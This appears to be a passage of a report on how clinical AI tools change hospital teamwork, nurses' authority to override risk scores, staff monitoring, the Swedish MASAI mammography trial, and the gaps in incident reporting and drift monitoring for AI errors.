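Suppose a program rates the invented patient with pneumonia as low risk and schedules checks every four hours. Her nurse has noticed the faster breathing and wants to check every hour. In one hospital, the nurse can simply change the interval. In another, she can change it but has to choose a reason from a menu, and a manager reads the list of exceptions the next morning. In a third, only the charge nurse, who runs the ward for that shift, can change it, and the charge nurse is busy with an admission. The program gives the same advice in all three hospitals, but the nurse's judgement counts for much less in the third than in the first.

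A nurse has to explain herself only when she disagrees with the program. At the end of a long shift, keeping to its four-hour interval takes no effort, while departing from it takes a few minutes and perhaps a conversation with her manager. Under rules like these, even a nurse with no automation bias may follow advice she doesn't trust.

In the National Nurses United survey, 40% of nurses whose workplaces used automated predictions said they couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement, according to Advisory Board (2024). Locking scores can be good design, because a hospital can't evaluate a model if anyone can edit its outputs. But nurses still need to be free to act against a score and to have somewhere to record their doubts. In 2026 California lawmakers were considering a bill to protect doctors and nurses from retaliation if they override automated recommendations, according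 to CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026). Such a bill makes sense only if clinicians who are allowed to override a recommendation may still be afraid to do so.

Developers' choice of training data also affects whose judgement counts. ANA-New York, a nurses' association, reports a concern that developers of nursing algorithms use nurses' notes and care plans less than other professions' data. The deterioration alert in the 74-unit trial is a counterexample, because its model relies on what nurses write down.

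### Scheduling, monitoring and charting in one union's hospitals

The fullest recent account of nurses losing this kind of control is *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, an American policy research centre that is openly sceptical of the AI industry. It covers a scheduling program, a patient-monitoring system and AI charting in Epic's record system. According to El Financiero, Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states between April and June 2026, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United.

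HCA Healthcare, a large American hospital company, developed the scheduling program, Timpani, with the data company Palantir and uses it in more than 130 hospitals. It plans staffing 30 days ahead from forecasts of patient demand and from nurses' preferences. Nurses in the focus groups said it had scheduled them for six shifts in a row and for shifts they had asked to have off, and that one intensive care shift had been badly understaffed. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom the report calls Luke, said that nobody at his hospital could change a published schedule, and that a team in Nashville controlled it and staff could reach that team only through the app.

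HCA replied that nurse leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it. Both accounts could be accurate, for example if Luke's manager had this power but didn't know it or rarely used it. Counts of the schedules that local managers changed at each hospital would do much to settle the question.

HCA also said that nurses get 98% of their shift preferences over millions of shifts a year. That leaves about 20,000 unmet preferences in every million, more than enough to produce the complaints in the report. The percentage doesn't show whether a ward had enough experienced nurses on a given night. A local manager making the rota by hand might know that two of the five nurses on Thursday had just qualified, and swap one of them. WUSF's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) describes a union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani, in which respondents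 said it made understaffed shifts, or shifts with the wrong mix of skills, more likely. One emergency nurse said it added agency nurses for part-shifts at quiet times and left gaps at busy ones. Palantir has called the union's claims baseless and says its software prevents deaths. Neither claim is hard to test, because hospitals know how many patients and nurses they had each hour before and after the change.

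Alex, a nurse in Nevada, said his hospital had replaced the sitters who stayed with patients at risk of falling. One remote worker, who he thought was in Oregon, watched patients at five facilities by video, though he didn't know how many patients. A remote watcher may spot a patient climbing out of bed as quickly as a sitter would, and can cover more rooms. But a sitter also talks to the nurse, and can mention that the patient keeps asking for a wife who died years ago. Under the remote system, the nurse goes to the room on an instruction from someone she has never met.

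Wells and Park also discuss Oxevision, a camera system that estimates heart and breathing rates, but none of the nurses in their focus groups had used it. They found it in British psychiatric units and two behavioural health centres in Colorado, so that part of the report gives little evidence about the American wards where the 16 nurses work.

On charting, the report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse based on several nurses' experiences. She checks a patient's AI summaries and AI-generated orders for errors, suggests corrections, and encounters at least eight kinds of AI in one night. Because she is a composite, her shift may include more problems than any one real nurse faced in twelve hours. The broader complaint is that hospitals expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

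HCA dismissed the comments of 16 people affiliated with a union as an unreasonable way to measure a tool's effect. That is a fair objection to any claim about how common the problems are. The report acknowledges that it can't show how often nurses have such experiences, or whether for-profit, non-profit and public hospitals differ. The union was also campaigning against HCA's work with Palantir, so nurses with complaints had good reason to take part. Sixteen people can still establish that a problem exists. If one nurse can't find anybody able to change her schedule, her hospital has a problem to look into, even if such cases are rare.

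### Checking, correcting and translating

Someone has to do the checking that Susan does, but hospitals seldom schedule staff for it. The nurses who relayed Sepsis Watch alerts at Duke did similar hidden work, which relied on tact. Elsewhere, this work is mostly reading and correcting.

Black Book Research surveyed 1,919 clinicians for *Clinicians Have Become Healthcare's Human Middleware* (2026). Of the 1,069 who currently used AI, 19% said it meaningfully reduced their work overall, and another 46% said it saved time in one part of a task but added review, correction or validation elsewhere. Black Book advises hospitals to subtract the time spent reviewing, correcting and escalating from the time the tool saves.

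A hospital that follows this advice has to count other people's time as well as the doctor's. A scribe that saves a doctor 16 minutes a day saves no time overall if its notes lead to two extra four-minute calls with a nurse, because each call takes up two people's time. An evaluation that timed only the doctor's typing would still show 16 minutes saved and leave out the nurse's eight minutes.

Nurses also have to sort false alarms from real ones. In Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, said there were so many false alarms that it was hard to know when an alert was accurate. Michelle Collins, a nursing dean at Loyola University, agreed that software misses signs nurses notice, such as a patient's expression or smell, but said people aren't perfect either and it would be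 foolish to reject the technology completely. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that Epic's sepsis model spread widely before evaluations found it much less accurate than Epic had advertised. By then, using it was hospital policy, and nurses had to deal with the alerts. Epic says that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes and that a second version performs better.

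Translating between a program and a patient is harder to see. In Susan's story, a discharge program on a wall screen can't understand an older man's accent, and he doesn't understand how to arrange his follow-up appointments, so he throws a shoe at it. On a real ward, a nurse would explain the appointments herself. The program's records might show a completed discharge but not the twenty minutes she spent on it.

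Some tools do remove work. McKinsey reports that Mercy Health, an American hospital group, used an AI-written care plan to cut the time nurses spent on end-of-shift notes by 83%. The figure covers only the notes, so nurses may have spent some of the saved time checking the plan, but a reduction that large probably still saved time overall. Frontline nurses led the introduction, which probably helped because they know which parts of a note their colleagues read.

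### Nurses who feel watched

A tool that records nurses' work can also let their managers monitor them. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* (2026) reports an August 2026 Black Book survey of 202 nurses.

| What nurses reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Individual activities can be traced to a nurse | 71% |
| Felt watched or tracked by at least one AI system | 65% |
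| Had extra documentation to explain exceptions | 57% |
| AI dashboards replace direct discussion of clinical context | 55% |
| Changed the timing of documentation or the order of care to avoid negative flags | 52% |
| AI-derived data used in performance reviews or coaching | 51% |
| Used workarounds to reduce alerts | 49% |
| Felt safe overriding AI | 38% |
| Less willing to report a near miss | 33% |

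For example, a nurse may be due to give a drug at two o'clock when the patient in the next bed falls. She helps a colleague lift him and gives the drug at 2.25. The dashboard shows the late dose but not the help she gave. In the survey, 59% said individual metrics do not show teamwork. If her manager asks about the delay, she can explain it in seconds. If the manager reads only the dashboard, the nurse may decide next time to give the drug first, or to give it late and record it as given at two.

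Staff who adjust their entries to avoid flags distort the manager's view of their work and change the information on which the next deterioration alert depends. The survey doesn't show how often nurses record false times, as opposed to charting promptly to avoid a flag, which would improve the record.

Black Book is a market research firm that describes itself as independent and focuses on healthcare technology. TechTarget doesn't report how the firm chose the 202 nurses. In a different study that year, *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), Black Book Research picked a panel of managers for their roles and warned that the findings weren't national rates. Even a random sample of 202 would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. The sample also seems to overrepresent hospitals that use a lot of AI, since 51% of the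 nurses used ambient AI for documentation when hospitals had only begun to extend it from doctors to nurses.

The figures are therefore good evidence that some nurses have changed how they work because of tracking, but not that half of all nurses have. They also can't separate the effects of AI from those of older monitoring, because even a record system without AI lets managers see when a nurse scanned a drug.

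CalMatters found the same worry among nurses on Kaiser Permanente's advice lines, whose job is to talk with patients. Seven current and former nurses said managers criticised those who spent more than 15 minutes on a call, that call time counted towards a monthly score, and that AI systems had rated their empathy and tone of voice. One described an elderly woman who had just learned that she had terminal cancer and needed to talk. The nurse wanted to stay on the line but cut the call short because she feared a reprimand. Kaiser says it doesn't use average call time to assess performance or to enforce limits on calls. The accounts conflict, and the nurses' union was starting contract talks with Kaiser at the time. But even if Kaiser's account is right, the nurse's fear of a reprimand harmed that patient.

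### Why other studies sound more hopeful

Nurses in other studies are more positive. When McKinsey's 2026 survey asked nurses what would ease their concerns about AI, 54% chose strong protection of patients' data, 54% chose evidence that AI improves quality and safety, and 38% chose a say in the design of tools. None of the eight most common answers concerned staff tracking. That may be because few nurses worry about it, or because a question about AI in healthcare makes people think of patients.

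Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software to hospitals, commissioned an Ipsos survey in which 54% of nurses said generative AI can improve collaboration and communication. The survey measured opinions about what the technology could do, and the company benefits from a favorable result.

Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Experiences With Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 210 intensive care nurses at six hospitals in Egypt and interviewed 14, between December 2024 and February 2025. The interviewed nurses described AI tools as potentially helpful for communication, alerts and reviewing information, but worried about trust, overreliance and a loss of empathy. The nurses were young, with an average age under 26, and the researchers relied on the nurses' own accounts of which tools they had used. The survey tested whether nurses who tended to decide by intuition missed more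 care than analytical ones, and found no significant link after adjustment. The study did not compare wards with and without AI, so it can't show that AI improved communication between colleagues.

*Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Huotari, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 qualitative studies from before December 2024, across a range of settings. It grouped clinicians' accounts into five findings, including one on professional roles and workforce dynamics and another on communication and interaction. Clinicians were therefore raising these subjects before ambient scribes became common. The review includes expectations as well as experience, and what clinicians expected in 2023 is weak evidence of what happens on wards in 2026.

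These results may conflict less than they seem to. The Egyptian nurses described tools that give a nurse information about a patient, and so a reason to speak to a colleague. Much of the Black Book survey concerned tools that report on nurses to their managers, which can replace a conversation. A single product can do both, since an alert that prompts a nurse to check on a patient can also record how long she took. No study here tested this explanation directly by comparing the same alert with and without a report to the manager.

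Nurses may also gain standing when a tool makes their work easier to notice. Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach, which is separate from the New York hospital system, is trying Epic's ambient scribe on a general ward. Nurses there say their findings aloud during head-to-toe examinations. The hospital's chief nurse says in TechTarget's *After success with physicians, Mount Sinai Medical Center expands ambient AI* that patients have begun asking about checks they hadn't known nurses were making. The pilot is at an early stage and has no figures yet, but the effect is plausible because the family doctors in Toronto described something similar.

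Doctors and nurses also disagree about how much say nurses have in decisions about AI. *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026) reports a survey of 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries. In it, 41% of nurses said their views were rarely or never reflected in these decisions, but only 19% of doctors thought that was true of nurses. Yet 46% of nurses believed AI enhances their autonomy, compared with 37% of doctors. Perhaps nurses have more to gain from a tool that supports their judgement because they often need a doctor's order to act. Some doctors, who already had that authority, may feel they are losing some of it to the tool.

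### How colleagues judge a doctor who uses AI

A doctor who consults an AI tool may also lose standing with other doctors. Haiyang Yang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested this in 2025 by asking 276 practising clinicians to each read one of three descriptions of a physician and rate the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The physician who used no generative AI scored 5.93, the one who used it to verify a decision scored 4.99, and the one who used it as the main tool for making a decision scored 3.79. Ratings of competence followed the same pattern.

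Describing the tool as a check recovered a little over half of the lost points. The same clinicians rated generative AI a mildly favourable 4.30 for helping to ensure accuracy, and rated a tool customised for their own institution 4.96. They seem to have accepted that the technology could be useful but still thought less of a colleague who used it.

The participants were judging a few sentences about a stranger, and probably think differently about someone they have worked with for years. The experiment also predates much of the growth in AI use, and a habit that most colleagues share is harder to look down on. The descriptions were of a physician, so the ratings don't show how colleagues would judge a nurse.

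If doctors continue to be judged less skilful for using AI, they have a reason to keep quiet about it. A junior doctor who presents a diagnosis on a ward round will look more skilful if she doesn't mention that a chatbot suggested it. But the consultant would question the diagnosis differently if he knew where it came from, perhaps by asking which of the patient's details she had typed in. If he mentioned his own use of the tool, including the times it was wrong, it would be much easier for her to do the same.

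Doctors' authority also depends on being able to give reasons. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital, which used AI for breast cancer, lung cancer and the assessment of children's bone age. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologist's first opinion without any explanation, which left the radiologists less certain.

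Only the lung radiologists consistently used the AI tool's results in their final judgements. When the tool disagreed with them, they checked its findings against the scan and their own knowledge until they could explain the disagreement, a practice the researchers call interrogating the AI. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and largely left the results out of their decisions. They made judgements much as they would have alone, although on paper they were working with AI.

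One possible reason is that lung software marks a spot on the scan, showing the doctor where to look, while a bone-age program gives an estimated age. That can't be the whole explanation, because mammography programs usually mark spots too. The study covered three departments in one hospital, so it can't separate the effect of the task from the effects of the tool, the workload or the local leadership.

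The tools also predate language models, whose written reasoning may make a disagreement easier to examine, though examining it still takes time. A department that buys software to read scans faster but allows no extra time for disagreements is in effect asking its radiologists to either ignore the tool or accept its output.

### What the professions have asked for

The American Nurses Association brought together leaders from practice, education, regulation and industry on 22 April 2026. They agreed that the risks of AI include the erosion of professional judgement, unclear accountability and extra mental load from badly introduced tools (American Nurses Association, 2026). They also set out five actions, including nurse-led guardrails, a nursing AI playbook and better AI education.

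The report's principles, as HIT Consultant summarises them, go further, holding that nurses should be the final authority in all care decisions and that opaque systems are incompatible with professional accountability. The first principle puts a nurse's judgment above a program's, but it doesn't settle what should happen when a doctor agrees with the program. The second, taken literally, would rule out unexplained risk scores like the one Duke's nurses relayed to doctors, and a hospital that dropped every such model might lose some that save lives. The Association can't compel hospitals to follow either principle. Its chief nursing officer, Brad Goettl, wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI (Hagland, 2026).

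Unions can bargain for enforceable terms on AI. National Nurses United is more hostile to AI than most American unions, which tend to ask for a part in introducing it, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. In January 2026, 15,000 members of a different union, the New York State Nurses Association, went on strike with AI among their concerns. They returned to work in February with contracts that the union said included safeguards on AI.

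An early test came at Montefiore, a hospital group in the Bronx. In February, 12 nurses who reviewed whether insurers would cover patients' care returned from the strike and had to start using Datavant, a program that speeds up sending records to insurers. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026) reports that Montefiore laid off all 12 in July. The nurses felt that AI had replaced them, which Montefiore denies. Its spokesperson called Datavant's tools a nonclinical program for paperwork and didn't say whether they use AI, although Datavant calls the product an AI platform on its website. A contract clause on AI protects nurses only from what it defines as AI, and a clause about patient care may not cover nurses who work on insurance files.

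## Safety checks, incident reporting and monitoring

A contract or hospital rule can protect a nurse's right to overrule an AI tool, but the nurse first has to notice that the tool is wrong. Hospitals already have routine checks for catching errors, most of which predate clinical AI. An AI tool can make these checks less effective without anyone deciding to drop them, because staff may keep doing a check long after it has stopped catching many errors.

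### How a routine check stops working

Suppose the invented patient's swollen calf turns out to be a blood clot, and she needs an infusion of heparin, a blood thinner. Too much can cause dangerous bleeding, so two nurses each work out the rate from her weight and compare answers. The hospital then buys a program that calculates the rate from the patient's record. It gives about 1,200 units an hour, based on a recorded weight of 67 kg. Both nurses compare the pump with the screen, see that they match, and sign. But a doctor guessed that weight on Monday to get past an order form. The patient weighs 52 kg and should be getting about 940 units an hour.

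An inspector would still find the two signatures the rule requires, but neither nurse now has a reason to look at a small woman and question a recorded weight of 67 kg. The program does prevent arithmetic errors, which may have been more common than wrong weights, so patients could still be safer overall. The hospital won't know unless it counted both kinds of error before it bought the program.

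Other checks can fade in similar ways.

| Safeguard | How it catches errors | How a tool can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading | Two specialists read the same scan separately | Both see the same marks, so they tend to miss the same things |
| Double check | Two nurses each work out a dose | Both confirm the program's number |
| Questions at the bedside | A clinician asks about allergies, drugs and symptoms | The answers are already on the screen, so the clinician doesn't ask |
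| Incident reports | Staff describe errors so that others can prevent them | The clinician corrects the output and sees nothing left to report |
| Audits | Reviewers compare a sample of records with a standard | The tool fills in the record, which then meets the standard whatever the care was like |

Audits are probably the easiest safety checks to pass without delivering the care. Once a program writes the care plans, a reviewer who counts those with fall precautions will count every plan, whether or not anybody lowered the bed.

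Experiments on deference make it plausible that a hospital's routine checks fade after it adopts an AI tool, but the experiments tested individuals, and nobody seems to have counted how often this happens in hospitals.

### A Swedish trial that removed a check on purpose

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

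*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results, on cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

| | AI-supported screening | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
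| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screens | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with no significant rise in false positives. Cancers that appear between screens are the best test of whether removing the second reader did harm, because they include those that screening missed and tend to be aggressive. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in these cancers, and the result narrowly met that criterion. The rate was 0.88 times that of the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which is consistent with anything from 35% fewer of these cancers to 18% more. The trial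 therefore does not establish the 12% reduction that headlines reported.

Gommers and colleagues also report that AI-supported screening caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for two readers. These percentages favour any method that finds more cancers, even if some are harmless. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Part of the difference is probably due to cancers in the other group that the next screening round will find. Some of the extra cancers found in the AI group may also grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and finding those leads to needless treatment. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, and about half of the increase in cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue was high-grade, which suggests that many of the additional cancers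 mattered.

MASAI differs from the heparin example because the researchers chose which check to remove. They kept the second reader for the highest-scoring mammograms, picked a balancing measure that would expose the harm they feared, and followed the women for two years. The design was weakest when the software gave a cancer a low score, because the woman then lost her second reader and the remaining radiologist probably had no useful mark to go on either. The 82 cancers include any missed this way, so the trial also tested that weakness.

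Other trials removed a different check. In ScreenTrustCAD, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviews, AI replaced one of the two radiologists for every woman, and one radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. The review advises against averaging the results of such trials because they were designed to answer different questions.

The MASAI result may not hold everywhere. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. An understaffed department might give the single reading to someone less experienced. Two years of follow-up also cannot show how well radiologists will perform after a decade of reading mostly alone.

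Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI in breast cancer screening. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that getting started is "a rather low bar" and mainly requires connecting the software to existing systems. She has also called for continuous monitoring of how AI affects each screening programme. Installing the software is much easier than organising this monitoring, so some programmes may remove the second reader and never learn how many cancers they missed.

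### Why AI errors seldom become incident reports

Slides published by the US National Academies describe a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. The doctor and patient agreed to stop the drug, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus."

A doctor who spots a mistake about a stopped drug in an AI scribe's draft can change one word and sign the note. The fix takes seconds, while an incident report might take ten minutes. The error is technically a near miss, which a hospital in Pennsylvania would have to report, but she may well see the draft as unfinished work and correcting it as her job. In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, about one draft in twenty contained an error that could have done serious harm if left uncorrected. At that rate, if doctors reported every such error, a hospital producing 1,000 drafts a day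 would receive 50 reports a day, far more than any safety team could investigate. But unless somebody collects the corrections, the hospital can't find out whether its scribe often gets stopped drugs wrong.

Even when doctors are willing to report an AI error, the incident form may have no category for AI. They then file the report under "medication" or "equipment", and people who later search for AI errors won't find it.

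If the pharmacist misses the error, the tool's part in it is even harder to see. She renews the drug, it harms the patient's kidneys, and the investigator finds a note signed by the doctor telling her to continue it. Unless the hospital kept the recording or the unedited draft, this looks like an ordinary human mistake. Some clinicians also have other reasons to stay quiet. Some doctors feared that noticing one of a program's mistakes would make them responsible for the rest, and some surveyed nurses felt less willing to report near misses when software was tracking them.

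Incident databases contain little about AI. Pennsylvania's database, the largest of its kind in the United States, received more than 300,000 reports in 2024. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (Matthew Taylor, 2025) describes how its researchers looked for events that AI had caused, prevented or detected. In the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, the head of Pennsylvania's data team says few reports have involved AI. More of those reports describe AI catching a problem than causing one. Several describe a radiologist missing a fracture that the software then found.

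AI can help by catching what radiologists miss, but the reports can't show how that benefit compares with the harm. When AI catches a miss, hospitals already expect staff to report the human error. When a radiologist dismisses a false mark from the AI, most people would say that nothing happened. Jones is unsure whether a clinician who rightly ignores a bad recommendation has an event to report. The database would therefore contain more cases of AI catching human errors than of humans catching AI errors, even if the two were equally common.

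*ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey of 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety and risk. In the past year, 31% had come across a wrong or misleading AI output, and 9%, or about 11 people, said one had reached a patient or affected a decision. Another 35% weren't sure. Since most AI scribe drafts in one careful test contained errors, any hospital that uses a scribe has almost certainly had wrong outputs. The survey is probably better evidence of how few errors these leaders hear about than of how often the tools fail.

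Clinicians' comments about a tool may be a better source than incident reports. Pollet, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) found descriptions of patient-safety problems in feedback that users of an AI scribe had submitted at a large American hospital system. Commenting is easier than filing a report and doesn't require deciding whether an "event" took place. But comments come only from people who noticed an error and chose to mention it, so they can show which kinds of error occur but not how many.

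### What American device reports contain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a national database of medical device problems. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Most of the reports involved just two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose app.

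Those two products aren't necessarily the most dangerous. Their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and the database doesn't record how often people used each device. Two reports recorded deaths of glucose app users, but neither family thought the app was to blame. The database lists a missed heart problem as an injury from a scan-analysis service, though the company traced it to an analyst's mistake. Two reports about a remote monitoring system that failed to send emergency alerts counted only as malfunctions, because nobody happened to be hurt.

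For research on care teams, the missing information is a bigger problem than the misclassifications. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Without this information, researchers can't tell whether a device failed on a hospital ward or in someone's home.

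Other researchers have also had trouble telling whether AI contributed to reported incidents. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024), 108 of 429 reports about AI devices possibly involved the AI, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of AI devices had reports of adverse events, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. That could mean AI devices are safer, or that their failures are harder to recognise. Recalls show that some do fail. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* cites a count of 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

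Babic and colleagues argue that better reporting forms wouldn't solve the problem, because many AI failures aren't events. If a program gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease and she doesn't have it, that isn't a malfunction, since one in five patients with that score should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the program is badly wrong, and no single patient's case would reveal it. Similarly, if doctors ignore a triage program because they find it useless, they have no malfunction to report, and the hospital keeps paying for a safeguard nobody uses.

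An earlier study of reports from 2015 to 2021, cited by Babic and colleagues, found that 10 of 18 problems with how people used AI devices harmed a patient, compared with 33 of 248 problems with the devices themselves. People may report misuse mainly when someone gets hurt, which would exaggerate the difference in harm rates. The database also covers only what the FDA treats as a medical device, so it would normally miss an ambient scribe sold as documentation software.

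### What MedStar, Duke and ECRI do now

Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) describes two American hospital organisations that have changed their reporting systems. At MedStar Health, whose researchers had found the scribe errors, staff filing a safety report can indicate that AI may have played a part. Raj Ratwani, who directs its human factors centre, called this "a weak solution" because staff often attribute the problem to something else. MedStar is working towards regular testing of its AI tools. Ratwani compared the plan to an evaluation run by Leapfrog, an American hospital-rating organisation, in which hospitals enter made-up orders to see whether their software catches the dangerous ones. This kind of testing finds errors without relying on ward staff to suspect the tool, but made-up cases can't show how staff respond to it on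 a busy day.

Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is adding an AI flag to its safety reports and has opened an inbox for complaints that don't concern safety. Clinicians who understand AI join the reviews of flagged events. The inbox could pick up changes in teamwork that a safety form would miss, such as a tool sending messages to the wrong person. But Nicoleta Economou, who runs Duke's programme, says staff and patients may not know that AI was influencing care, in which case they wouldn't know to use the flag or the inbox.

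Software could supply much of the missing information. *From model failure to system harm* proposes that a report on an AI incident include the product and version, the tool's output, what the user did in response, and if possible how many times people had used it. A nurse can't be expected to know the version number, but the hospital's computers can attach it automatically, along with a list of every tool that accessed or changed the patient's record that day.

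Vendors have less reason to look for errors when hospitals carry the liability. Ratwani pointed out that contracts for electronic records typically protect the vendor and leave the hospital liable, and he sees the same pattern emerging with AI. He wants vendors and hospitals to share responsibility.

A single hospital may also see a particular error only once. ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, has collected confidential reports about medical technology since 1972, and in August 2026 it expanded its reporting network to cover AI errors and near misses. Its engineers follow up each report with the organisation that sent it and can warn hospitals and manufacturers. This should help when several hospitals have noticed the same fault, but not when they have all missed it.

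### A model that looks worse because it worked

A hospital could compare a model's predictions with patient outcomes instead of relying on incident reports. This comparison is good practice, but it can be misleading when the predictions change the care patients receive.

Suppose a deterioration model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would get worse without extra care, and nurses and doctors who respond to the alerts prevent half of these cases. Only 20 of the flagged patients then get worse, so the model appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. Suppose the model also misses another 20 patients who get worse. If staff had not acted on the alerts, it would have caught 40 of 60 deteriorating patients, or two thirds. Because they did, it appears to have caught only 20 of 40, or half. If staff had prevented all 40 flagged cases, the record would show 100 false alarms, and a manager might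 reasonably switch the model off.

Stanford's figures show something similar. Patients just above the alert threshold of 65 had fewer escalations than those just below it, so anyone judging the score by outcomes alone would conclude that patients become safer once they pass the threshold.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients are unlikely to survive intensive care. With full treatment, 60 of them would die, but doctors trust the model and treat them less aggressively, so 80 die.

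| Invented example | Bad outcomes among 100 flagged patients, usual care | Bad outcomes once staff act on the prediction | How the model looks | What happened to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert that leads to more care | 40 | 20 | Worse | 20 fewer deteriorated |
| Prognosis that leads to less care | 60 | 80 | Better | 20 more died |

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) prove mathematically that a model can harm patients and still pass the usual tests. In their example, a model predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours won't live long, so doctors stop giving them radiotherapy, even though these tumours may respond best to it. The patients die sooner, as the model predicted, and it still ranks patients correctly by how long they live. They also show that if a model's probabilities match the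 outcomes equally well before and after doctors start using it, it can't have changed which patients do well, so it was useless for making decisions. Their proof doesn't show how many harmful models pass the usual tests.

A hospital can make matters worse by retraining its deterioration model on data from a year in which the alerts were running. The 20 rescued patients appear in that data as people with rapid breathing and falling oxygen who turned out fine, so the new model underestimates how dangerous these signs are. The next patient who has them gets a lower score and no alert, and so may not get the care that rescued the others.

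In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Akhil Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated how acting on a model's predictions affects later models, using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They set a model to catch 90% of the patients who would die and varied how often doctors acted on it and how well the treatment worked. After one round of retraining, the model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell by between 9% and 39%. Because hospitals run several models at once, the team also tested combinations. A model for predicting death lost between 8% and 15% of its specificity if it was built after doctors had begun acting on a model for kidney injury. When both models ran together, each reduced the other's accuracy by between 1% and 28%.

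These figures depend on assumptions about doctors' behaviour that hospitals can rarely check, and the simulation covered only intensive care, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and suggested that hospitals may need to record when a model has influenced care. For an alert, this would mean recording who received it and what they did next.

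### Drift that nobody sees

Models also get worse for ordinary reasons, a problem called drift. Babic and colleagues distinguish a change in the patients, such as when a hospital opens a cancer centre, from a change in what a given sign means for a patient's health. COVID-19 brought both kinds of change at once. In the weeks after the first COVID-19 patients arrived, sepsis alerts more than doubled at a group of American hospitals, because the virus produced many of the same signs as the bacterial infections the model had learned to detect.

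A surge like that is hard to miss. Gena Lawday, the chief quality officer of a Virginia hospital group, worries more about slow change. In Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality leader warns*, she says clinicians may see a gradual loss of reliability rather than a clear failure. She names changing documentation habits as one cause, which means one tool can make another less reliable. Suppose a model treats a burst of extra notes as a sign that a nurse is worried, and the hospital then gives its nurses ambient scribes. Every patient's notes get longer, and the model may lose that signal even though both products work as intended.

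If the share of flagged patients who get worse falls from 40% to 20%, staff may be preventing the deterioration, or the model may have drifted and become less accurate. To tell which, someone has to find out what the nurses and doctors did after each alert. Lawday adds that hospitals have someone responsible for monitoring drugs and equipment, but most may have no one in that role for AI.

### What the guidance asks hospitals to watch

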